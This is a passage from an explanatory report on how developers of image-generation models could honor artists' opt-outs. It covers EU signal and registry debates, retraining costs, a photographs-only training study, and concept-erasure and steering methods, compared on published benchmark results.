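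False matches do less damage here than Bitkom implies. Suppose the software wrongly matched one in every thousand pictures in a dataset of two billion. The developer would lose two million pictures but would probably not notice the difference in the finished model. A missed copy, however, means the artist's opt-out has failed. A developer who took opt-outs seriously could therefore set the matching threshold low and accept the losses.

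An 18-month trial called CommonsDB suggests that the lookups themselves are manageable. It collected 6.5 million signed declarations about the rights in works, and the whole index fit on hardware no bigger than a Mac mini, according to *Reflecting on the CommonsDB Final Conference* (McCarthy, 2026). A developer can keep a local copy like this and avoid the delays that Bitkom complains of in Spawning's registry. McCarthy works for Open Future, one of the organizations behind the trial. The declarations came from museums, archives and Wikimedia's Swedish branch, which have staff to catalogue their collections, so the trial didn't show whether thousands of individual illustrators would register their work. It also didn't show how well the codes would pick out their pictures among billions of others.

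A registry also can't establish who owns a picture. The European Commission's feasibility study, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, says an EU registry would not "adjudicate ownership". Someone could therefore falsely register Lind's work. If the false entry is an opt-out, the developer loses a few pictures. The harm is greater if an impostor can record permission to train on her work, or change her opt-out later.

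### The Commission's attempt to agree on a list

A developer can follow only the opt-out signals it knows to look for. Under the EU's code of practice, signatories follow robots.txt. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) explains that they must also comply with protocols adopted by standards organizations or identified by stakeholders in an EU-level process. The Commission has been running that process since late 2025.

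The Commission asked for comments on seven systems, including TDMRep, signed statements inside files, and Spawning's registry and ai.txt file. The consultation closed on January 23, 2026, according to CMS's *AI Training vs Copyright* (2026). The Commission intended to compile a first list from the answers, according to the questionnaire quoted by Open Future (2026). It held a workshop on June 2. Participants from all sides disagreed, and the Commission postponed the second workshop.

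Bitkom, which represents more than 2,300 companies, including nearly all the global technology firms, objected to all seven. Some of its members would have to build and run the checks. It reported that fewer than 3% of sites used TDMRep and that fewer than 50 images carried a signed training statement. In *Copyright & AI*, published on an American technology trade group's site, De Champris (2026) argues that mandating such systems would fragment the web and raise costs, and that the Commission should leave the matter to bodies like the IETF. He also complains that the Commission kept technology trade associations out of the workshops. If so, the Commission will find it harder to call any resulting list "generally agreed".

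The industry's technical criticism is mostly sound, and rights holders themselves complain about stripped metadata. Its argument from low adoption is weaker, because few site owners will install a signal that crawlers are free to ignore. The IETF isn't a quick alternative, because its working group had agreed on little by the end of 2025. Waiting for it would leave robots.txt as the main signal, which places little burden on developers and can't protect copies on other people's sites.

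Rights holders want different things. CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, asked the Commission to recognize IPTC metadata, which its members' files often already contain. AEPO-ARTIS, a group of performers' organizations, worries that a fixed list would narrow what developers have to do. Signatories now have to look for suitable signals themselves, and once there is an official list, they might look only for the signals on it. This fear is reasonable, and the Commission could address it by treating the list as a minimum.

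The proposed registry divides them too. STM's *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* warns that it would be expensive to build and maintain and would not settle whether AI companies comply. STM represents scientific publishers, who sell licenses for text and data mining and can afford to run their own signals. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) supports both a common standard and an EU registry. The organization promotes open licensing and has an interest in rules that let people reuse works without guessing at their status. In October 2026 it still saw "no agreed standard".

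The registry has made more progress than the list. Preiss (2026) reports in *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* that the Commission's feasibility study, published in July, found the idea workable and proposed a trial. McCarthy reports that in September a Commission official announced a pilot with the EU's intellectual property office. That office would run a central search layer, while national bodies or collecting societies would handle registration. If Lind belonged to a society that registered its members' works, she might not have to do much herself.

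Britain has been more cautious. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concluded that existing tools don't meet all rights holders' needs and that adoption and compliance are problems. It proposed supporting voluntary tools and keeping regulation under review.

### Imitations made by earlier models

Even if a developer removed all 340 of Lind's files, traces of her style could get in through synthetic data (pictures or text produced by an earlier model) if the earlier model had learned from her work. Neither robots.txt nor a fingerprint of her paintings would catch these pictures, because they are new.

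The same material also reaches datasets through the open web. BNN Bloomberg reports that in 2024 the British watercolorist Matty Burnham found a Pinterest account that posted AI versions of his paintings and listed them for sale through fake profiles. If a crawler collects those imitations with captions that name him, a new model can learn to associate his name with something like his style, even if its training data contains none of his real paintings.

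Rasin, a law student, argues in an article against opt-out schemes that a developer would have to generate a new synthetic dataset every time a rights holder opted out. Removing an artist's indirect influence would require that, but honoring a training opt-out doesn't. If Lind asks that nobody train on her works, her request doesn't cover imitations that don't copy any of them. A developer could honor it in full and still release a model that produces paintings a bit like hers.

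### Retraining after a late opt-out

If a developer has already trained on Lind's pictures, the full remedy is to remove them from the dataset and retrain from random weights. The developer then has to withdraw the old model, or people will keep using it.

Ren and colleagues report that training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 600 million images took 150,000 hours of computing on A100 chips, a type of data-center processor. That is a little over three weeks with 256 chips running at once. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, a rate assumed here for illustration, the run costs $300,000, before staff and failed attempts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022, and a large current model probably costs far more to train.

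But a developer can handle many opt-outs in one training run. If 100,000 artists opted out during the year and the developer left all their works out of its next model, the run would cost $3 per artist. The developer was probably going to train a new model anyway, so the extra expense would mostly be for finding the files. Rasin is right that a late opt-out takes immediate effect only if the developer retrains each time, but the developer avoids most of that cost if artists can wait for the next version.

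The wait can be long. According to the composer's essay, a year passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release to all developers, so an opt-out can be too late even for a model that nobody outside the company has used yet. The next version may not help either. If the developer builds it by training the old weights further, it can retain what the old model learned from Lind's pictures, even if the new data contains none of them.

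According to the essay, no opt-out scheme has required a developer to retrain from scratch and withdraw its earlier models. Even that would be incomplete for an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall copies people have downloaded.

### Teaching painting to a model trained on photographs

In their photographs-only experiment, Ren and colleagues tested what happens when a developer excludes nearly all art rather than just one artist's work. They started with a large collection of photographs captioned by a language model. They discarded pictures with art-related words in the captions, which removed 4.7%. Then they used CLIP to compare the pictures with art terms and discarded the closest matches, another 16.7%. This left 9.11 million photographs.

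In the samples of 10,000 images that they checked by hand, the share containing some kind of art fell from 3.15% before filtering to about 0.7% after, which still leaves roughly 65,000 such images in the full set. The sample taken after filtering had no paintings, but a sample of that size can't rule out a couple of thousand in the full set of nine million. By comparison, they estimated that more than 191 million of the images used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, about a third, contained art.

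They built their model to the same design as Stable Diffusion 1.4 but trained its image components from scratch. They also replaced the text encoder, CLIP, which had learned from both images and text, with one trained only on text. The new encoder may have processed descriptions of Van Gogh's brushwork, but it had no images to connect them to. Training took 11,432 chip-hours, about a thirteenth of what Stable Diffusion took. The model did well on photographs like those in its training data. On a standard set of everyday photos it did worse than Stable Diffusion, with an FID of 23.60 against 12.54 (lower is better).

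Next they trained the LoRA adapters for the 17 artists, on 9 to 50 paintings each and about 22 on average. The captions described each scene and added a made-up tag for the style. The training program minimized two errors together:

total error = style error + 50 × content error

The style error measures how badly the model predicts the noise in one of the paintings when the caption includes the tag. The content error measures how much its predictions differ from the original model's when the caption lacks the tag. Training the adapter to reduce both errors ties the style to the tag and changes the model's other pictures as little as possible.

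The adapted model scored higher on style similarity than Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artists' names (0.34 against 0.22). Raters saw three paintings by an artist and chose which of two generated images matched the style better, and 76.2% of them chose the adapted model's image. The researchers kept 2,242 answers from 42 people across all their comparisons. The adapted model scored slightly lower on content preservation, which measures what the pictures depict (0.21 against 0.26).

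This comparison favors the adapters because they learned from example paintings, while Stable Diffusion was given only a name. In a separate test, the researchers gave both models adapters and had them restyle existing pictures. Raters liked both models' results about equally, which is better evidence that a model can learn a style without having trained on art.

Training on art did help with another method, StyleAligned, which takes the style from a reference picture during generation. StyleAligned reached a style similarity of 0.47 with Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 0.22 with the photograph model. The photograph model with its adapters won 31.5% of comparisons against StyleAligned with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Excluding all art from the training data can therefore make some kinds of imitation less effective, but not the kind that involves training on a few examples.

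The researchers also estimated which training images had most influenced particular generated pictures. For one in Picasso's style, the top five were all paintings from the adapter's training examples. For Matisse and Lichtenstein, the top images were photographs. The model seems to have learned from ordinary photos a lot that is useful for painting, such as how colors and shapes fit together in a scene.

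Ren and colleagues suggest that a company could offer a model trained without art and add adapters only for artists who agree and perhaps get paid. They acknowledge that restricting training data may not protect a style if a handful of pictures is enough to copy it.

Lind's own opt-out would change much less than their filter did. It would remove her 340 files but leave the work of every other watercolorist who hasn't opted out, so the model could still paint lanterns and wet streets at night. If the exclusion were perfect, no developer would have used her pictures, and the model could not have memorized any of them. Using her name in a prompt would probably have little effect, unless the data included imitations labeled with her name. But anyone who saved the 40 copies could train an adapter on them to imitate her style, starting from a model that could already paint in watercolor.

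## Editing a trained model to remove a style

A developer who has already trained a model on Lind's pictures and doesn't want to retrain it can try to edit her style out, which is called concept erasure. The developer identifies the style, usually with the artist's name and sometimes with sample pictures, and the method changes the model's weights. The developer then runs or releases the new weights in place of the old ones. If the edit works, the model no longer produces images in Lind's style when a user types her name, and its other images are as good as before.

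Like the inference-time controls, erasure happens after training, so it can't honor Lind's training opt-out. But unlike data exclusion, it doesn't require the developer to find every copy of her work, including the 40 stray ones. Gandikota and colleagues point out that a model may have learned a style from a large and unknown part of its training data, and their method doesn't use that data.

### Reversing the guidance

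Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the artist's name. The developer makes two copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other. The copy in training partly generates an image for the prompt "Nora Lind". The frozen copy then predicts the noise in this half-finished image twice, once with her name as the prompt and once with a blank prompt. The program combines the two predictions into a target:

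e* = e(empty) − n[e(style) − e(empty)]

It then adjusts the copy being trained so that the copy's prediction for "Nora Lind" moves toward e*. The term in brackets is the effect of her name from the guidance formula, but here it is subtracted. The value of n sets the strength of the erasure.

With the earlier values of 0.20 for e(empty) and 0.30 for e(style), setting n = 1 gives a target of 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. Lind's name used to raise the prediction by 0.10 and now lowers it by the same amount. Guidance then multiplies this difference during image generation. If the blank prediction hasn't changed and w is 7.5, the guided prediction is 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.55, compared with 0.95 in the original model. The edited model therefore moves away from her style when a prompt includes her name.

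A larger n erases the target more thoroughly but does more damage to other images. When Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity, n = 1 removed 83% of it and cut a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. With n = 10, they removed 92%, but accuracy fell by 34%.

The result also depends on which weights the developer trains. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt influences the picture. ESD-u changes the other layers of the image network. When the researchers erased Van Gogh with ESD-u, pictures in other artists' styles also lost parts of his style. ESD-x mostly affected prompts that contained his name, so they recommend it for erasing artists' styles. But ESD-x may do little for Lind if a user describes violet shadows and white-edged lanterns without naming her.

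*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* tested ESD-x on four modern artists, including Kelly McKernan and Thomas Kinkade, and on the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. Thirteen people looked at five real works and a sixth image, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made the sixth. Real works averaged 3.85 and the original model's imitations 3.21. After erasure, the model's imitations averaged 1.12, so nearly all the ratings were 1. Works by human artists with a similar style averaged 3.16, almost the same as the original model's imitations, which suggests how hard it is to separate one artist's style from another's.

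### Rewriting the link between a name and a picture

ESD trains the model step by step, whereas a closed-form edit calculates the new weights directly from a formula, usually within seconds or minutes. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced a closed-form edit called UCE.

UCE works on two sets of weights in the cross-attention layers. One set turns the text encoder's numbers for each word into a "key", which helps determine where in the picture the word has an effect, and the other turns them into a "value", which determines what the word contributes there. The developer supplies the names to erase, a replacement such as "art", and a list of names to preserve. UCE then finds the weights that minimize

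total error = Σ (new output for an erased name − old output for "art")² + Σ (new output for a kept name − its old output)²

A toy version with a single weight shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the old weight is 1, and the encoder represents Lind as 1 and another watercolorist, who hasn't opted out, as 0.5. The old outputs are then 1 and 0.5. The developer wants to change Lind's output to 0, which is the output for "art" in this example, and keep the other painter's at 0.5. The error is (W − 0)² + (0.5W − 0.5)², which is smallest at W = 0.2. Lind's output falls only to 0.2 and the other painter's falls to 0.1, so the edit leaves some of Lind's style and removes most of the other painter's.

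Real encoders use hundreds of numbers per word, which makes it much easier to treat two names differently. The compromise remains wherever their representations overlap. In *HOSE*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) report that a weak preservation term lets the edit damage other images, while a strong one leaves the erasure incomplete. Their method instead allows changes only in directions that the preserved concepts hardly use. In their tests on harmful content, it caused less damage than other closed-form edits but still reduced image quality somewhat.

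Erasing only the artist's name can also miss information in the rest of the prompt. A text encoder reads words in context, so in "a Nora Lind painting of a harbor", the numbers representing "harbor" also contain information about Lind. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed this by replacing the representation of "puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt. The model still drew a puppy.

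MACE, a method for erasing many concepts at once, therefore begins with the surrounding words. A closed-form edit makes "harbor" in Lind's prompt behave as it would next to a generic term. Next, MACE trains a separate LoRA adapter for each name, using eight pictures generated by the original model, to reduce the name's influence on the image. Imitators use the same kind of add-on to teach a model a style. Finally, a second closed-form calculation merges all the adapters into the model's weights.

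Lu and colleagues train the adapters mostly on the later steps of generation. In the early steps, a model draws only a vague outline that could become many different people or scenes, so changing those steps to erase Bill Clinton can also spoil images of Bill Murray.

### Training against altered prompts

Users can often get around a simple erasure by altering the prompt. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvUnlearn, a method that includes this attack in training. AdvUnlearn repeatedly searches for a small change to the prompt that makes the edited model produce what the original would have produced, then updates the weights to erase the concept under that altered prompt too.

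In a test on removing nudity, attacks succeeded against ESD 73% of the time. Plain adversarial training cut that to 43% but made ordinary pictures worse, raising FID from 18.2 to 26.5, compared with 16.7 for the unedited model. To limit this damage, Zhang and colleagues added a set of ordinary prompts and penalized any change in the model's predictions for them. They also edited the text encoder instead of the image network, which better balanced robustness and image quality and produced an encoder that developers can use in other models.

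*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) first alternates attacks and defenses to collect inputs that bring the erased concept back. It then erases the concept in a single round of fine-tuning that accounts for all of those inputs, using a related "anchor" concept to limit damage to the model's other outputs.

Researchers disagree on how much damage remains. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) ranks STEREO and AdvUnlearn among the best methods for keeping pictures faithful to their prompts. *ActErase* (2026) found that STEREO removed all four target objects completely but reduced the scores for other objects to 39–60%, compared with 65–73% for a milder method. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) also reports that STEREO significantly degraded concepts it was supposed to keep.

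The teams probably disagree partly because they measured different things. A model can still follow everyday prompts well after losing the concepts closest to the erased one. This loss is serious when the erased concept is an artist's style, because the closest concepts are other artists' styles.

### Scoring an erasure

A good erasure must remove the style both when a prompt names the artist and when it asks for the style in other ways, while leaving other artists' styles unchanged. Most studies measure removal for prompts that name the artist with CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches a text. A lower score for "a painting in the style of Van Gogh" after the edit counts as an improvement.

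A low CLIP score for the artist's name doesn't prove that the style is gone. CLIP learned from web images and captions, so it probably associates Van Gogh's name with sunflowers and starry skies as well as thick brushstrokes. An edit could lower the score by removing the sunflowers and leaving the brushwork, or by turning the painting into a photograph. CLIP may also have learned little about Lind's name, in which case her score would be low before any edit.

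Other measures also have limits. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) adds a style classifier to the CLIP comparison, but a classifier can recognize only the artists it was trained on. Some teams use LPIPS, which measures how different two images look, to compare pictures made from the same prompt and starting noise before and after the edit. *DuMo* (2025) found that ESD rearranged the scene in its Van Gogh pictures, so a large LPIPS change can result from a different composition and be little evidence that the brushwork changed.

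For Lind, a better test would compare the edited model's pictures with her real paintings, using human raters or the style similarity score CSD. It should include prompts that describe her style without naming her. It should also compare pictures in other watercolorists' styles with those artists' real work, to find out who else the edit has affected.

### Erasing one artist

*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods, including its own closed-form edit, OCE, on the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Monet. For Van Gogh, ESD's images matched the artist's name least, scoring 20.1, followed by OCE and UCE at about 21. MACE scored 23.5. ESD also changed unrelated images more than OCE did, with an FID of 13.6 against 7.2 between the edited and original models' images.

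The ranking of the eight methods changed from painter to painter. Forget-Me-Not was third best on Picasso, at 21.2, and worst on Monet, at 25.2. So a developer who has tested an erasure method on one artist can't assume it will work on another.

Erasing even one artist's style can affect pictures in other artists' styles. According to *DuMo*, erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-x changed Van Gogh pictures by 0.40 on the LPIPS scale and pictures in other artists' styles by 0.26. With UCE, the changes were 0.25 and 0.05. A changed picture may still be a good imitation of an artist whose style was meant to be kept. In the ESD user study, raters were more likely to accept pictures in the kept artists' styles as genuine after ESD-x than after two other methods, which steer the model during generation.

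Erasing a style may leave famous works in place. *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) found that the model may have memorized *The Starry Night* so well that removing Van Gogh's style doesn't remove the painting. If Lind has made both a style opt-out and an output opt-out, the developer would therefore need to test them separately. The paper's solution is to erase the title as well as the artist, but it's not obvious what a developer should erase for an untitled picture of a night market.

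### Erasing a hundred artists

Lu and colleagues took 200 artists whose styles Stable Diffusion 1.4 can imitate, erased the styles of 100 and tried to keep those of the other 100. They used prompts such as "Image in the style of" followed by the artist's name. The table gives the CLIP match for both groups and the FID for everyday scenes.

| Model | Match, erased artists (lower is better) | Match, kept artists (higher is better) | FID, everyday scenes (lower is better) |
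|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.63 | 28.90 | 14.04 |
| ESD-x | 20.89 | 21.21 | 15.19 |
| UCE | 21.31 | 25.70 | 77.72 |
| MACE | 22.59 | 28.58 | 12.71 |

ESD-x weakened the model's imitations of the kept artists almost as much as those of the erased ones, so a user who asked for an artist who had never opted out would also have got a poor imitation. MACE preserved nearly all of the match for the kept artists but left slightly more of the erased artists' styles than ESD-x and UCE did. There is no agreed score at which a style counts as gone, so the table doesn't show whether MACE's 22.59 is low enough.

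UCE's result is hard to reconcile with its developers' own test. Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists and got an FID of 15.09, barely worse than the original model's 14.49. They had UCE preserve the other 900 artists on a list of 1,000. In a similar test on celebrities, Lu and colleagues gave UCE only 100 names to preserve. If they did the same with artists, the shorter list could explain much of the difference. UCE would then be usable for erasing 100 artists, provided the developer also lists hundreds of others to preserve.

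### Damage to related concepts

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) examined six erasure methods, including ESD, UCE, MACE and AdvUnlearn, in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They wrote 5,056 prompts about 79 everyday objects in different sizes, colors and materials, and generated four pictures for each prompt. They used image-recognition models to check whether the right object appeared.

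Before erasure, the checks found the requested object about 92% of the time. Afterwards they still found erased objects in 23% to 35% of cases, mostly when the prompt was less similar to the erased phrase. Models with "bird" erased, for example, could still draw a red bird. Objects that should have stayed appeared only 53% to 68% of the time, and the drop was largest for those closest to the erased one. Models with "blue couch" erased could no longer draw a blue chair.

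Erasing a broad category rarely stopped models from producing its members. After "vehicle" was erased, models edited with every method still produced vehicles more than 90% of the time when the prompt asked for a particular kind, such as a car. Properties of the erased object also appeared on other objects in the picture. When the prompt asked for a wooden bench and a bird, one edited model left out the bench and drew a wooden bird.

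The study didn't include styles, so its percentages don't apply directly to Lind. But the pattern suggests that erasing her name could weaken the styles of other people who paint lanterns in watercolor, while some prompts that add detail to her name could still produce her style.

*From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* tested styles directly and found that erasing one damages distant concepts nearly as much as closely related ones. For each erased concept, the researchers chose eight closely related concepts, eight moderately related and eight distant ones, and measured how much pictures of each changed. If the damage were even, each group would have a third of it. After object erasure, the closest group had 39% and the most distant 29%. After style erasure, the figures were 35% and 33%.

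A developer who tries to protect other artists by listing Lind's nearest neighbors would therefore miss much of the damage. The researchers have a reason to stress the faults of editing, because the method they propose leaves the weights unchanged, and the gap between styles and objects isn't huge. But the result is plausible, since the weights that carry Lind's style also help produce many other pictures.

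Nora Lind's name is easier to isolate than her style. An edit can break the link between her name and night markets without affecting the model's ability to paint them, and it will have little effect on other watercolorists. But honoring her style opt-out means stopping the model from producing her look under any description, and to do that a developer would have to weaken features that thousands of other artists share.

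### When thousands of artists opt out

Erasing one more artist takes very little computing time. In Sun and colleagues' tests on celebrities, removing 100 names took about half an hour with ESD or MACE, about four seconds with OCE and two with UCE. The number of artists that can be erased is limited by how much the model can lose before its image quality drops.

The UCE paper shows that limit most clearly. Gandikota and colleagues erased between 1 and 1,000 artists and measured the quality of everyday pictures. FID, for which lower is better, stayed between 14 and 16 up to 100 artists, then jumped to 72 at 500 and 85 at 1,000. The score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell from 31 to 21 and then 17. Erasing that many artists therefore worsened even unrelated pictures, such as a dog on a beach. The researchers suggest that the model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its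 general abilities. Lu and colleagues also found that MACE performed worse as the number of erased celebrities rose from 10 to 100, and they doubted that it would extend to thousands.

Newer methods do better on long lists of celebrities. After OCE erased 100 celebrities, a face detector recognized them in 3.4% of pictures and recognized the celebrities meant to be kept in 94.4%. Artists' styles are probably harder to erase. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* found that the single most important cross-attention layer accounted for 72% of an erasure's effect for celebrities, 26% for objects and 21% for styles. Erasing a face takes a more concentrated change than erasing a style, so results for 100 faces are little evidence of how well a method would erase 100 styles.

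Long lists are even harder to handle when the erasure must also resist attempts to undo it. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) describes a method called RECE, which repeats UCE's kind of edit against inputs that bring the erased concept back. In Sun and colleagues' test, RECE completely erased 100 celebrities, but the detector then recognized only 22% of those the model should have kept.

Opt-outs also arrive over time, and damage to the model accumulates if a developer applies ESD again for each new artist. Gandikota and colleagues saw this in the UCE paper and limited ESD's total training when they compared the methods. Saha and colleagues found a benefit in erasing concepts one at a time, but their concepts were 63 variants of the same object, such as red couches and large couches, and they measured how completely the couch disappeared. Their result doesn't show that a developer can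 erase a long series of different artists' styles without badly damaging the model.

A more sensible procedure is to keep the original weights and recalculate the whole edit whenever the list grows, which takes seconds with a closed-form method. The developer would still have to retest everyone on the list, since adding Lind could weaken the erasure of someone who opted out last year. None of these results is evidence that a developer could erase 5,000 artists and still have a good model.

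### Which models and artists the evidence covers

Most of these figures come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Saha and colleagues also tested versions 1.5 and 2.1, with similar results. Hosted models are missing because outside researchers can't edit their weights.

Some newer open-weight models have no separate cross-attention layers for UCE or OCE to edit. Sun and colleagues adapted OCE to one of them, FLUX.1 dev, by editing other layers that process the prompt. In their example pictures, Van Gogh's style disappears while Monet's and Picasso's remain. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) trains newer generators to maximize a reward for erasure. This work makes it likely that erasure can be adapted to current designs, but it doesn't show that a developer could remove the styles of a hundred living artists from one model.

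The choice of artists is a bigger gap. The standard style test, from the ESD paper, uses Van Gogh, Picasso, Rembrandt, Warhol and Caravaggio. All five are dead, and their work appears all over the web under their names. The model therefore learns a strong link between name and style, which editing can locate and reverse. The ESD user study included living artists, but only ones Stable Diffusion was already known to imitate. Lu and colleagues likewise drew their 200 names from a database of artists the model can copy.

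A little-known illustrator like Lind would probably not be in such a database. If the model has barely learned her name, e(style) and e(empty) are nearly equal, so the bracket in ESD's formula is close to zero and the training has almost nothing to reverse. The developer could report that the edited model doesn't respond to her name, although the unedited model hardly did either.

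## Steering the model away from a style during generation

Steering acts while the model generates each image and, unlike concept erasure, leaves the weights unchanged. A provider can adjust the noise prediction, the prompt embedding, the network's activations or, in newer models, the direction in which the image changes at each step.

### Subtracting a style from the noise prediction

The simplest method is negative guidance, which many image programs offer as a "negative prompt". At each step the network makes an extra prediction with only the artist's name as the prompt, and the program subtracts the effect of the name. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, give the formula, which in this notation is

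steered prediction = e(prompt) − λ[e(style) − e(empty)]

The number λ sets the strength. The bracket is the same one that ESD reverses in training.

Suppose, as before, that Lind's name alone raises the prediction from 0.20 to 0.30, and that a prompt for a harbor in her style gives 0.34. With λ = 1, the steered prediction is 0.34 − 0.10 = 0.24. Now suppose another user asks for a city bus, and the prediction is 0.25. If the bracket is still 0.10, the program lowers this to 0.15, even though the picture has nothing to do with Lind's style. A large fixed λ therefore damages unrelated pictures, while a small one can leave much of the style in place.

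Choi and colleagues' method adjusts the strength of the correction at each step. It treats the style as present when the prediction for the user's prompt is far from the prediction for a blank prompt and close to the prediction for the style. It applies no correction below a threshold, and above it the correction grows with the excess.

In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 30 people chose the artist of each picture from five names. Without steering, they recognized Van Gogh's style 84% of the time. Negative guidance cut this to 38% and the adjustable version to 26%, not far above the 20% expected from random guessing. People still recognized the other four artists about 82% of the time with either method, compared with 80% without steering. In a separate test on Kelly McKernan, a living artist, GPT-4o recognized the style in 80% of unsteered pictures, 20% with negative guidance and 5% with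 the adjustable version.

Strong guidance can suppress its targets well but substantially degrade what it should preserve. The strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, a related guidance method, did both in the tests in *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026), which covers ten cartoon and game characters and five artists' styles.

### Editing the prompt's representation

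Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, remove the artist before generation starts, from the text encoder's numbers for the prompt, which are called an embedding. Their program encodes "Nora Lind" and a blank prompt, and takes the difference as the direction for her name. It then measures how closely the user's prompt aligns with that direction and converts the result into a presence score between 0 and 1. If the score is at least 0.5, the program calculates

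edited prompt = prompt − score × [embedding("Nora Lind") − embedding("")]

Otherwise the prompt goes through unchanged. Like MACE, the method also treats the words around the name, since the subtraction covers the whole embedding.

Xiong and colleagues repeated MACE's 100-artist test. The CLIP match for the erased artists fell from 29.63 to 20.75, lower than MACE's 22.59. The match for the kept artists barely changed, from 28.90 to 28.84, and FID for everyday scenes stayed at the original model's 14.04, as expected if everyday captions never triggered the edit. But every style prompt in the test named the artist, so the result doesn't show whether the program would react to a prompt that only described the style, such as one asking for violet shadows and white-edged lanterns.

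Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025) steer the model inside its text encoder in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a signal as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A developer trains it once, finds the features that respond to an artist's name but not to a list of concepts to keep, and scales those features down during generation. The program uses the autoencoder's reconstruction error to check whether a prompt contains a target concept, and passes on the original signal if it finds none.

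When this method erased 100 artists, their match score fell to 19.88, while the kept artists' score stayed at 29.02. Images generated from 10,000 real users' prompts also barely changed, with an FID of 1.07 compared with 16.70 for MACE. However, the autoencoder's training data included 200 artist names from the same list that supplied the test artists. Tian and colleagues say that erasing more concepts needs no further training, but these results are weak evidence that this holds for an artist like Lind, whose name the autoencoder might never have seen.

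### Removing a direction from the internal signals

Other methods work inside the image network. *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdaVD, which changes the cross-attention "values" as the model runs, whereas UCE edits the weights that produce them.

If v is the value for a word in the prompt and t is the value for the artist's name, full removal gives

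new value = v − [(v · t) / (t · t)] t

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If v = (3, 4) and t = (1, 0), then v · t is 3 and t · t is 1, so the program subtracts 3 × (1, 0) from v and gets (0, 4). This removes the part of v that lies along t and leaves the rest unchanged.

Suppose a style is represented by two numbers, the first for soft watercolor edges and the second for white lines around lanterns. Lind's pictures have both, so her style is (3, 4). Another watercolorist, who paints no lanterns, is (2, 0). Removing the direction (1, 0) takes the soft edges from both, leaving Lind with (0, 4) and the other painter with (0, 0). Anything two styles share along the removed direction disappears from both, regardless of which artist it belongs to.

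AdaVD limits this damage with a gate that weakens the removal for words whose values point in a different direction from the artist's. The gate helps less with artists who resemble the target. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, July 2026) proposed CARE, which keeps the gate but also records the values of a few styles to keep and shrinks the parts of the target direction that those styles share.

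A more realistic direction for Lind would be a mixture such as (1, 1). Plain removal at full strength would then turn the other watercolorist's (2, 0) into (1, −1), halving the soft edges. If that painter is on CARE's list and CARE uses the setting from its style tests, the direction becomes roughly (0.05, 1). The other painter's style becomes about (2, −0.1), almost unchanged, and Lind's (3, 4) becomes about (2.8, −0.1). A picture requested in her style would still look like a watercolor but lose the white lines.

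The table shows what happened when Upman and colleagues removed Picasso's style. The FID columns compare pictures in each kept style before and after the removal, so a lower figure means a smaller change.

| Method | Match, Picasso (lower is better) | FID, Van Gogh | FID, Monet | FID, Warhol | FID, Caravaggio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.06 | – | – | – | – |
| Negative prompting | 26.14 | 111.35 | 91.11 | 116.24 | 121.82 |
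| AdaVD | 26.99 | 5.49 | 2.33 | 9.38 | 7.05 |
| CARE | 26.99 | 5.18 | 1.69 | 7.53 | 4.36 |

Negative prompting suppressed Picasso more strongly than CARE did, but it pushed FID above 90 for all four kept styles. Picasso was CARE's least favorable case. When Van Gogh was the removed style, the match was 23.63 with CARE and 24.90 with negative prompting. Upman and colleagues ran only CARE and copied the figures for the older methods from the AdaVD paper, whose procedure they followed.

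A high FID shows that the pictures changed, but not that the kept styles disappeared. In Choi and colleagues' test, people recognized the kept artists as often with negative guidance as without it. A user who asked for a Monet would probably still get a Monet-like picture, though not the same one the original model would have made.

CARE's results also depend on which styles the developer chooses to protect from removal. In a test that removed Bruce Lee's face, protecting similar people raised the match after removal from 17.19 to 22.88, so more of his likeness remained. If styles behave the same way, protecting the styles closest to Lind's would also protect part of hers.

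*ActErase* replaces signals in the model instead of subtracting from them. The developer runs the model on one prompt with the target style and one without, and finds the signals in the feed-forward layers that are stronger with it. During generation, the program overwrites those signals with stored averages. A classifier's top five guesses included Van Gogh for 96% of the test pictures before steering and 10% after. For Picasso, the figure fell from 100% to 30%.

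The same paper reports that after AdaVD removed Van Gogh, everyday pictures had an FID of 166.5, compared with 17 for the unsteered model, and hardly matched their prompts. The AdaVD paper, however, reports only small changes. Upman and colleagues also found little damage when they ran AdaVD in a smaller test on celebrities, so the poor results seem more likely to come from a setup problem in the *ActErase* comparison. A provider would still be wise to test AdaVD on ordinary prompts before relying on it.

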